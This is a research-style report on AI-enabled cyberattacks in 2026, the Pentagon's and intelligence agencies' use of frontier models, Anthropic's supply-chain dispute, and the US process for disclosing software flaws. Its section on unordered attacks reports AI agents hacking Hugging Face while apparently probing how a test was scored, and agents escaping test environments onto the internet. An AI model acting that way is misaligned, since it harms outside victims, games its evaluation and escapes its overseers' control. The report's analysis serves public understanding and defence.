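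- Azerbaijan's cybersecurity agency described attempted intrusions in which AI models managed the main stages, in Report's *Cyberattacks on organizations involving AI recorded in Azerbaijan* (2026), published on 3 December.

In the Swiss case, "critical infrastructure" describes the victim and doesn't mean that the attack disrupted any services. The term would also cover a breach in which hackers only copied a power company's payroll.

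### Attacks that nobody ordered

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's account in Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), they reached parts of the company's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents took part. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, eleven days after the first hacking action that Hugging Face counted.

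Anthropic took longer to notice its own cases. On 30 July it disclosed three intrusions that had happened during misconfigured tests, some of which dated back to April. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) also lists Meta among the companies whose agents hacked their way onto the open internet. The evidence of AI's role is better here than in almost any criminal case, because the companies hold full records of their own tests, although they were slow to look at them.

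### How investigators tell that AI was involved

An AI developer's logs are the best evidence of AI use in an attack. When an attacker uses a closed model, every instruction to the model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can read it and compare its timing with events on the victim's network. Anthropic relied on such records in 2025. Google used its own logs to catch a Chinese-linked group designing an attack tool with its Gemini model, and disabled the group's accounts.

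If an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own machines, the developer has no log of its use. The attacker then has the only record and can delete it. The attackers Unit 42 traced used open-weight models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, and investigators learned what had happened from the logs of the attackers' own copy of Cairn. A closed model's log can also be misleading, because criminals buy stolen access to AI accounts and their activity is then recorded under the wrong customer.

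Without logs, investigators look for traces of known tools. Google says today's frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable patterns in network traffic and code. A match identifies the tool but gives little evidence of who used it, since anyone can download ARTEX. It also doesn't show how much the model decided by itself. Comments in the code, as with the May zero-day, may show that a model wrote a program, but not that it chose the target.

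Speed and volume are the weakest signs that an attacker is using AI. The FBI has seen attackers with ARTEX go from first targeting a network to privileged access in less than three hours, but skilled people with ordinary scripts can also be fast, and a script can try thousands of passwords without any AI. A stronger sign is an attacker that keeps changing its approach after each failure for hours, as the agents did at one of the universities.

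Much of the public evidence exists because attackers were careless. Google found an autonomous attack pipeline on an exposed server, and Amazon studied an installation of Cairn that anyone could open without logging in. More careful attackers, presumably including the best intelligence services, are therefore probably missing from the record.

### Old weaknesses

The NCSC warned on 24 November that attackers were using AI to exploit old weaknesses. It based the warning on incidents that British organisations had reported since September, and thought good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports the agency's explanation that these attacks cost little because free hacking tools work with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

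Patches cannot fix many of these weaknesses. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* mentions weak passwords and badly protected connections between programs, which had built up over years of neglect. Even if Project Glasswing found every flaw in Firefox, a company with an easily guessed administrator password would still be vulnerable.

The centre's annual review, which covers the year to the end of August, came to a similar conclusion. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. The university case is an exception, because the agents there found a previously unknown flaw, but only after many hours of trying simpler methods. Most victims are easier to break into.

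Figures on extortion also suggest that AI had changed ordinary crime less than the headlines imply, at least until the autumn. According to Antena 3's summary of a Financial Times article, the security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 attacks in 2020 in which criminals stole data to sell or to demand a ransom, and 7,100 in 2025, an average growth of 36% a year. It counted 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate the full year would bring 10,000, or 41% more than in 2025, which is only slightly faster growth than before. Orange found that some attackers in 2026 may have used AI tools, but that AI had not run any of the attacks automatically.

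These counts stop in September, just as the NCSC's "marked rise" begins. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* later reported, citing Reuters, that security companies could not keep up with requests for help. When one American company contacted its attackers to give in to their demands, they told it to wait because they were too busy.

### Measuring the damage

A cyberattack can reasonably be called devastating if it kills dozens of people, or deprives a large city or region of power, water, hospital care or access to money for several days. This is roughly what people mean by a "cyber 9/11". In *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026), the law professor William Banks says that a successful breach of part of the electric grid could leave customers without power for days or weeks. An attack could meet this definition without affecting the whole country. Kevin Mandia,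 who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios that a major attack would probably hit a few specific targets or one industry, because an attacker gains nothing by using up its best weapons on everything.

The closest case so far to a devastating AI-enabled attack came in the summer of 2026, when hackers attacked American water systems. They changed the water pressure in some towns, and local officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Officials warned that attackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that is common in critical infrastructure and played a key role in the water attacks. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut for four days around the same time. A specialist at the security company Nozomi Networks had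 medium confidence that the same group was behind both attacks, but nobody has shown that AI played a part in the British one.

| Case | AI's share of the work | Loss of an essential service | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude campaign, 2025 | 80 to 90%, by Anthropic's estimate | None reported | About 30 targets |
| Criminals' zero-day, May 2026 | Probably helped find the flaw and write the exploit | None | Google intervened before any damage |
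| Taiwan, July 2026 | Nearly all, according to Dream | None reported | Government bodies, suppliers and at least 7 energy companies |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | All of the attack | None reported | One company |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | At least one script | Changes in pressure, precautionary boil-water notices | Some towns |
| British power plant, summer 2026 | Not established | One plant for four days, no effect on wider supply | One plant |
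| Cairn espionage campaign, August to September 2026 | Most, with some human preparation | None reported | 10 organisations breached |

The accounts of these cases mention no deaths. The breach of Britain's benefits department in November doesn't meet the threshold either. The thefts can still do lasting harm, for instance to human rights workers whose contacts end up with a foreign intelligence service.

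Rushed updates, not an attacker, apparently caused the widest disruption of the autumn. According to Antena 3, American officials blamed such updates for the hours-long grounding of flights and for a day-long outage of Microsoft email in 70 countries. If the officials are right, the hurry to fix flaws before AI-equipped attackers find them has so far disrupted more people's lives than the attackers have.

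### The disaster scenarios and the sceptics

CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* imagines the United States in 2030 with mass power cuts, grounded flights, dead phone lines and banks that can't pay out money. Hospitals are on limited backup power and will soon lose their ventilators. Andrew Faulhaber, who wrote the paper, thinks AI makes this "unnervingly plausible" and that terrorists or individuals might carry out an attack that once only a state could.

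Faulhaber's main evidence is that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. Causing a national blackout would be much harder. Faulhaber notes that electricity comes from more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids. An attacker would have to get into many different networks, understand the equipment in each, cause the damage at about the same time and stop engineers from repairing it. AI can help attackers get into networks, and the water attacks suggest that it also helps them understand the equipment. There is little public evidence on whether it can help them coordinate the damage or prevent repairs.

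An attacker might not need to do all of this directly, because one failure can cause others. Skinner cites a 2018 federal study that warned that a hospital with electricity could still be unable to function if its water supply failed. The study also found that experts understood these dependencies poorly, so we can't confidently estimate how much damage a medium-sized attack would do.

Some former officials who spoke to Axios in February worried more about deliberate attacks, and others about accidents. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, feared that an adversary would cut the power and disable the backup systems. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, thought a model could already, in theory, pick out vulnerable hospitals and knock them offline. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was certain that an attack of unprecedented scale would come, perhaps within one to five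 years. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and Cyber Command, thought that states were wary of attacking the United States because it might retaliate outside cyberspace. He raised the possibility that a state with access to food or water systems could cause an outage by losing control of an AI agent.

The sceptics Johnson interviewed and quoted in September were mostly answering a different claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, replied that this was "not a credible warning", since Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, how the agents would keep control of the machines or how they would evade the police. Matt Tait, who used to work at GCHQ, dismissed the idea that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run in the wild,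 because they need machines found almost only in data centres.

Tait's point is a strong reply to the fear that nobody could switch off a rogue model, but it is less reassuring about attacks in general, because a model can do harm without copying itself. In the 2025 campaign, Claude attacked companies and governments while running on its developer's service.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the breaches by AI companies' agents seriously but objected to people using them as an excuse to predict doom. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said companies could monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though this would sacrifice some speed and capability. These measures are sensible for OpenAI or Anthropic, but they wouldn't stop a spy who runs an open-weight model on a rented server.

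Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise, according to Antena 3. He considers the AI companies' catastrophic scenarios a distraction from the criminals and states that already use AI.

Lee's main worry is the equipment in power stations, factories and waterworks. Attacks on it used to require rare expertise and months of expensive preparation. The United States and Israel, for example, built a physical replica of Iran's centrifuge system to test the Stuxnet virus before using it against the country's nuclear programme in 2009. Owners often left such equipment poorly protected because it was hard to attack. Hackers can now have an AI model read the manuals and study past accidents. Lee believes defenders could win, but he doesn't expect them to.

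Lee's view fits the evidence best. AI had a documented part in the attacks on American water systems, which did little damage. It is harder to say what the lack of a devastating attack implies about the future. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry virus in 2017, points out that most criminals have no reason to buy zero-days when they can trick someone into handing over a password. He suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling their best exploits, so outsiders see only the ones they choose to use. Criminals mostly want to be paid and states fear retaliation, but neither motive would restrain an agent that attacks without orders. OpenAI took eleven days to recognise that it had hundreds of such agents.

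## What do the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies want from these models?

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies want to use frontier models to find flaws in their own networks, break into other countries' networks, and learn what rivals will soon be able to do. They also want to use the models without asking a company's permission. Officials talk freely about defence, and two lawsuits have exposed the argument over terms of use in detail. There is much less evidence about attack, because American agencies keep their hacking operations secret.

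### Securing their own networks

A spy agency has the same reason as Mozilla to search its own systems with a strong model, which is to fix flaws before an enemy finds them. The NSA received Mythos through Project Glasswing. An unnamed US official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly secure government systems and that it had identified vulnerabilities within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

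These tests became notorious when Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He was referring to an internal exercise, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains. Red teams, which test an organisation's defences by playing the attacker, reportedly used Mythos to probe the NSA's own classified networks. Some people on social media took Warner's remark to mean that the AI had hacked the agency.

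Warner's claim is second-hand. He attributed it to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. He made it at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on innovation and affordability. The official record, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, one from a technology trade association and three from research institutes. None worked for the NSA, so none could confirm or correct him. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* wrongly places the remark in an Intelligence Committee hearing, which makes it sound more authoritative. Warner was also arguing for compulsory tests of new models before their release, and a frightening example helped his case.

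Twelve days later the official who spoke to the Associated Press gave a more modest account, saying that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, wrote on X that "it would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out the caveats.

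"Almost all" also means little because we don't know how many systems the agencies tested. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* paraphrases Warner as saying that the model had penetrated nearly every system it was tested against. We also don't know whether the testers gave Mythos a login, let it read source code or told the defenders not to intervene. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a foreign hacker would have to get into them before exploiting any flaws Mythos found.

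The British tests are another reason to doubt the literal reading. Mythos often failed to take over AISI's simulated company that spring, although nobody was defending the network. Real classified systems would probably not be much easier to take over unless skilled people were guiding the model. Most likely, expert testers with inside access used Mythos to find serious flaws in most of the systems they tried, much faster than they could have alone. The NSA declined to comment, and the anonymous official may have wanted to play down an embarrassing result. But even this modest reading of the claim gives the NSA a strong reason to want the model.

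The CIA's stated uses are defensive too. Dan Richard, the associate deputy director of its Digital Innovation Directorate, said in May that the agency saw potential to automate its response to threats. That could mean, for example, software that disconnects a computer as soon as it starts behaving strangely. Jamison (2026) reports in *CIA, Industry Officials Warn Advanced AI Models Reshaping Federal Cybersecurity* that Richard also stressed cooperation with industry, because private companies run 80 percent of the country's critical infrastructure. He was speaking at a cybersecurity company's conference, where a CIA official would be unlikely to discuss espionage, so we can infer little from his remarks about the agency's other plans.

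Intelligence agencies also need to protect their unclassified networks. In November hackers breached an unclassified system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, cites one person who confirmed the breach and another who said that the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. If the agencies used their best models only on their most secret networks, those models would not help protect the kind of system that the hackers breached.

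### Agencies without access

Civilian agencies wanted Mythos for the same defensive purpose, but many couldn't get it. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* reported in June that chief information officers at several agencies were frustrated, with some complaining that the White House had given them no guidance on using the model and others that they had no access to it. The intelligence community already had access. The article relies on five anonymous sources and doesn't name the agencies.

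The officials mostly blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that Cairncross then led. One source described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and said officials were watching private companies use such models while they were "arbitrarily blocked". Another said nobody in government had briefed them on Mythos. Anthropic had briefed the chief information officers itself in early May.

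One of the five was more sympathetic to the White House. This person said that the cyber director's office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. They also made the fair point that Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet" because agencies would still have to check each reported flaw and decide what to do about it.

But it isn't a good reason to keep the model from every civilian agency. A department could start by scanning one important system, and some chief information officers were already working with industry to patch faster. According to MeriTalk, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was trying to get frontier models through FedRAMP, the government's security approval process, more quickly so that agencies could test them. The intelligence agencies probably had the most valuable secrets to protect, but they also had some of the best defenders, while agencies with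 weaker defences had to wait.

### Commercial models on top-secret networks

General Rudd has set up a task force to put commercial models on the NSA's and the Pentagon's most classified networks, which officials call the "high side". He announced it in an internal email, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico story based on three people familiar with the effort. The task force covers both organisations Rudd leads, the NSA and Cyber Command. A Cyber Command officer heads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise. The models under consideration include those of OpenAI and Google.

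Most customers use a frontier model by sending text to the developer's servers, but analysts can't send top-secret documents there. The model has to run inside the classified network instead, and the task force has to determine whether it can do so safely. For example, a model that can search thousands of secret files might show an analyst something they aren't cleared to read. An AI agent that misinterprets its task could also do more damage on a classified network than on an office one, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents sometimes escape the environments their developers meant to keep them in.

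This arrangement also gives the government more control. Anthropic could read what the hackers asked Claude to do in 2025, but it presumably can't read what an analyst types into a copy of Claude on a top-secret network. A company that wants to forbid some uses must rely on the government's promises or train the model to refuse. Both became issues in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The task force could serve defence, attack or both. Charles Moore, a retired general and former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI was becoming essential in both offensive and defensive operations for detecting threats, prioritising vulnerabilities and making faster decisions.

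### Hacking adversaries

A model that finds flaws in Firefox can also find them in the software a foreign ministry uses. An American agency that discovers such a flaw could use it to break in, so it would have a reason not to tell the software's maker. Once inside, a military hacker has to do much the same work as the models did on AISI's ranges.

Paul Lyons, the Pentagon cyber official who called Mythos a watershed in May, went further than most of his colleagues, saying, "This is not evolutionary warfare. This is revolutionary warfare." He also said the Pentagon was considering whether private companies could do parts of its cyber mission, although a "warfighter" would still have to do the tasks that only a government may perform. For example, a company might search for flaws in an enemy's software while a soldier decides whether to use them.

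Lyons was predicting how war will change, and MeriTalk's account of his speech mentions no operation in which the Pentagon had used a frontier model to hack anyone. At the same event Polk, the White House budget office's cybersecurity official, admitted that the government was still working out the models' implications. The word "revolutionary" is therefore good evidence of enthusiasm at the Pentagon but reveals little about what its hackers were doing in May.

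Anthropic's Claude played a part in the January 2026 operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's Romanian article *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

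Neither account describes hacking. "Support" could mean summarising intercepted messages, planning supplies or suggesting targets, and some of these would worry a critic of military AI far more than others. The Maduro operation also took place three months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The public record of offensive use therefore consists of general statements by current and former officials, a task force that could help with attacks, and two operations that used Claude in unspecified ways.

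Still, the NSA and Cyber Command have probably at least tried using frontier models for attack. They have the mission and the staff, and the general in charge has seen what Mythos did to his own networks. The Chinese campaigns became public because developers had logs or because the attackers left a server exposed. An American agency running a model on a classified network avoids both risks, so it could use AI heavily without anyone outside finding out. But there would also be no public evidence if the models had turned out to be of little use.

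### Learning what rivals will soon have

The agencies also want to study a powerful model before their adversaries have one like it. Lyons said the United States held a strategic advantage because its companies were leading, while Polk warned adversaries could eventually use similar models for attacks. A government that has such a model first can find out which of its systems are most exposed and what an attack by the model looks like to defenders.

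How useful this is depends on how long the lead lasts. Anthropic estimated in the spring that comparable tools could be widely available within 6 to 24 months. AISI's measurements in July suggest that estimate was too optimistic, since they put leading open-weight models only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, developers can volunteer their models for up to a month of government tests before release. If a developer takes part and the lag stays the same, the agencies have about 5 to 8 months between first seeing a model and facing an open-weight equivalent. A rival state could shorten that time by stealing a model or building its own.

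The lead may be smaller still for some tasks. In June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, told the administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good". Many already used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. They had an interest in keeping access to Mythos, and AISI's tests showed it ahead of its competitors in April. But if the experts were broadly right, the agencies should use early access to prepare for attacks and can't count on having the tool to themselves for long.

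The evidence for this motive is mostly indirect. The Times had reported that some officials wanted first access to new models without a power to block them. That would equally suit an agency preparing for its rivals' future tools or one looking for new weapons.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the military began using Claude on classified systems. The relationship broke down the following winter over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

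The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier could add limits of its own, though neither claimed that the Pentagon could break the law. Under the Pentagon's wording, only Congress, the courts and the military's own rules would restrict its use of Claude. Anthropic's wording would let the company object to an operation even if government lawyers had approved it.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to drop the limits. On 3 March he declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. President Trump wrote on social media that "EVERY Federal Agency" should stop using Anthropic's products. The label kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it, which affected many more customers than cancelling one contract would have.

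Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other. The table compares the two cases.

| | Defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
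| Ruling | 27 August 2026, designation unlawful | 25 September 2026, designation upheld by 2 votes to 1 |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Effect | The court permanently blocked the designation | The designation remains in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, quotes CNN's report that she also found the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting without first following the required process. Lin accepted that the military should have wide latitude in choosing its suppliers, but she objected that it had gone further and set out to make a public example of one.

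The appeals court in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with some of their questions, and that Anthropic had objected that an operation the Pentagon was considering would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. It also held that the law didn't require the supplier to intend harm.

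By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government customers, after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited Claude's refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. So the risk is less that Anthropic would disable the model remotely than that the model would refuse certain tasks.

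The two courts' readings of the law can be compatible, because one statute covers adversaries and the other covers anyone, but their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the Washington majority thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order and its public advocacy had played no part. Lin concluded from the same events that Anthropic was being punished for its speech. The refused term is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. Lin's reading seems more convincing for Trump's order that every agency stop, because the refused term doesn't explain why he included agencies that have no weapons and do no spying.

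The majority also agreed that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the law requires before such an order, but called this a harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse, because it saw no broadly significant legal question to settle. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case, since it has reversed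 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a firm forecast, but the issue seems important enough to reconsider.

### Working around the ban

The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models after condemning the company, including in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In September, six months after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90 percent of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Some of the work was still running on Claude three weeks before the Pentagon's 30 September deadline to end all use. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the risk was too urgent for the usual procedures, even if the delay only reflects the time needed to replace a model on classified networks.

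The NSA's use of Mythos is a more striking exception, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and within about three months the NSA was testing Anthropic's newest model on its most secret systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, because the model was particularly good at finding and patching vulnerabilities.

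That distinction makes some sense, because a model that refuses an order during a battle could get soldiers killed, whereas refusing to scan a server causes a delay. But the distinction also means the Pentagon didn't think the company was too dangerous to let near classified systems. Officials worried about Claude's reliability in some military jobs and about Anthropic's right to object to those jobs, and "supply chain risk" is a misleading name for either concern.

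On 12 June the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by disabling them for all its customers. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 23 June that the NSA had lost access to Mythos amid the dispute. IBTimes UK reported that officials were negotiating to restore the spy agencies' access.

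The reports don't make clear whether the NSA lost its access because of the export order, the older quarrel or both. If the order was the cause, the government took a defensive tool away from its own experts while trying to keep it from foreigners. Washington's aims can easily conflict in this way, since the agencies need to use a model for their own defence while denying it to their rivals.

The administration was not entirely aligned on Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick's department includes CAISI, which needs AI developers to cooperate so that it can test their models, while the Pentagon mainly needs suppliers that accept its orders.

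Michael gave the Pentagon's latest position on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company's products were "definitely" supply chain risks. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for war, for its supply chain or for "those things that they refuse to do". This answer doesn't rule out using Claude or Mythos to look for flaws in the Pentagon's networks.

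Michael also described Anthropic's restrictions as broader than earlier accounts had, saying that the company forbade the use of its software for managing battles and developing weapons. Press reports of the negotiations mention only fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A general ban on weapons development would be a much bigger problem for the Pentagon, because its contractors build weapons. Michael may have been describing standard terms for all customers, or exaggerating. There is still no agreed public account of what Anthropic refused to allow.

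### Who sets the terms?

The dispute has shown that the government can't easily force a company to accept its terms, but it can make refusal expensive. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost its military business. It says it has lost billions of dollars in sales as a result, though no court has checked the figure. Its share offering in November still raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the value of its original Pentagon contract. A company that can raise that much can afford to refuse the Pentagon, but a small defence contractor with one big customer probably can't.

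The September ruling gives the government more leverage over other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the law was traditionally used against hostile or compromised suppliers. The Pentagon can now use it against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. OpenAI and Google have to consider this when they write their own terms for military use. If the full appeals court sides with Henderson, the Pentagon will have to show malicious intent, which will be much harder to prove against an American company that merely wants limits in its contract.

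There is a good argument for letting the government decide. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily overrule a company's usage policy. Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. On the other side, the law may lag behind what AI makes possible, particularly in surveillance, and a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks on uses kept secret from voters. Both arguments are good, but neither made it necessary for the Pentagon to bar contractors from using Claude on its projects. It could have bought from another company instead.

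It does have other suppliers. The task force is looking at OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI has gone further with America's allies, giving NATO access to its most advanced AI for cybersecurity in mid-November (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). That month NATO operators also built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help. Starting with an exercise is sensible because the operators can learn what the agents get wrong before anyone depends on them.

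When Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June, government agencies, banks and big companies in Britain and Canada, both NATO members, lost access without warning. So did AISI, although allies kept the older Mythos Preview. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said every nation would now be asking what it needed to achieve sovereignty. OpenAI is also American, so NATO's access to its models depends on the White House too.

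## When an agency finds a software flaw, does it get it fixed or keep it?

An American agency that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software is supposed to tell the maker, unless it has a strong reason to keep the flaw secret. A flaw in Windows might let the NSA read a foreign general's email, but until Microsoft fixes it, American hospitals are exposed to the same attack. Officials call the choice an equities decision because they have to weigh these competing interests, or "equities". The agencies probably disclose most of the flaws they review, but the government doesn't publish how many it keeps secret.

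Jason Healey and Michael Daniel write in *After the Flood* (2026) that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's makers. As President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, Daniel oversaw decisions about whether to disclose such flaws.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the Obama administration set up. In November 2017 the Trump White House published a charter for it, the first public explanation of how it worked, according to The Washington Times (2017). Under the charter, agencies disclose a flaw "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

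The Equities Review Board has members from ten departments and agencies: the Pentagon (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. A White House official directs the process. The NSA runs its secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, so an agency with a strong interest in keeping flaws also does the administrative work.

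1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, unknown to the public, submits it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day. Any member with an interest has five business days to agree or object.
3. If members disagree, their experts have seven business days to find a compromise.
4. If that fails, the board decides at its monthly meeting, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
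5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

Suppose the FBI found the flaw in the dental practice's website, and thousands of practices used the same software. Officials would consider how likely a thief was to find the flaw, how much harm he could do with it, and whether the practices would install a patch. They would also consider whether a suspect's records were on such a site and whether the FBI could get them some other way. Finally, they would consider the damage to relations with industry and allies if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

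The charter also has exceptions. An agreement with a foreign government or a private company can prevent disclosure. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid for a way into a terrorist's iPhone and said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. This exception could cover many flaws, since agencies buy many of their hacking tools and the sellers want the flaws to stay unpatched. Misconfigurations, like the one in Zero Energy's router, don't count as vulnerabilities. Flaws found in ordinary security research and meant for quick disclosure skip the review.

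The US government has published few figures on how often it discloses flaws. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The makers had already fixed some of the rest. The first official count for the whole government, which became public in early 2025, listed 39 disclosures in 2023. Ten of those were flaws that the government's review board had considered in earlier years. Neither figure shows how dangerous the remaining flaws were, so an agency could disclose 91% of its flaws and still keep all the most dangerous ones.

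The administration doesn't appear to have published a new charter since 2025, although it could have secretly changed its practice. Healey and Daniel called for changes in September 2026, and the security company Rapid7 called for updates to the process in a policy paper the same year.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. It let the agency run code on an unpatched machine without a password and without anyone clicking a link. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and collected valuable intelligence with it. Some of them had worried about what would happen if it leaked.

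In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The NSA knew it had lost control of one exploit, EternalBlue, so it told Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue used. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On 12 May hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a worm that copied itself from one computer to the next, scrambled the files on each and demanded about $300 in bitcoin to restore them.

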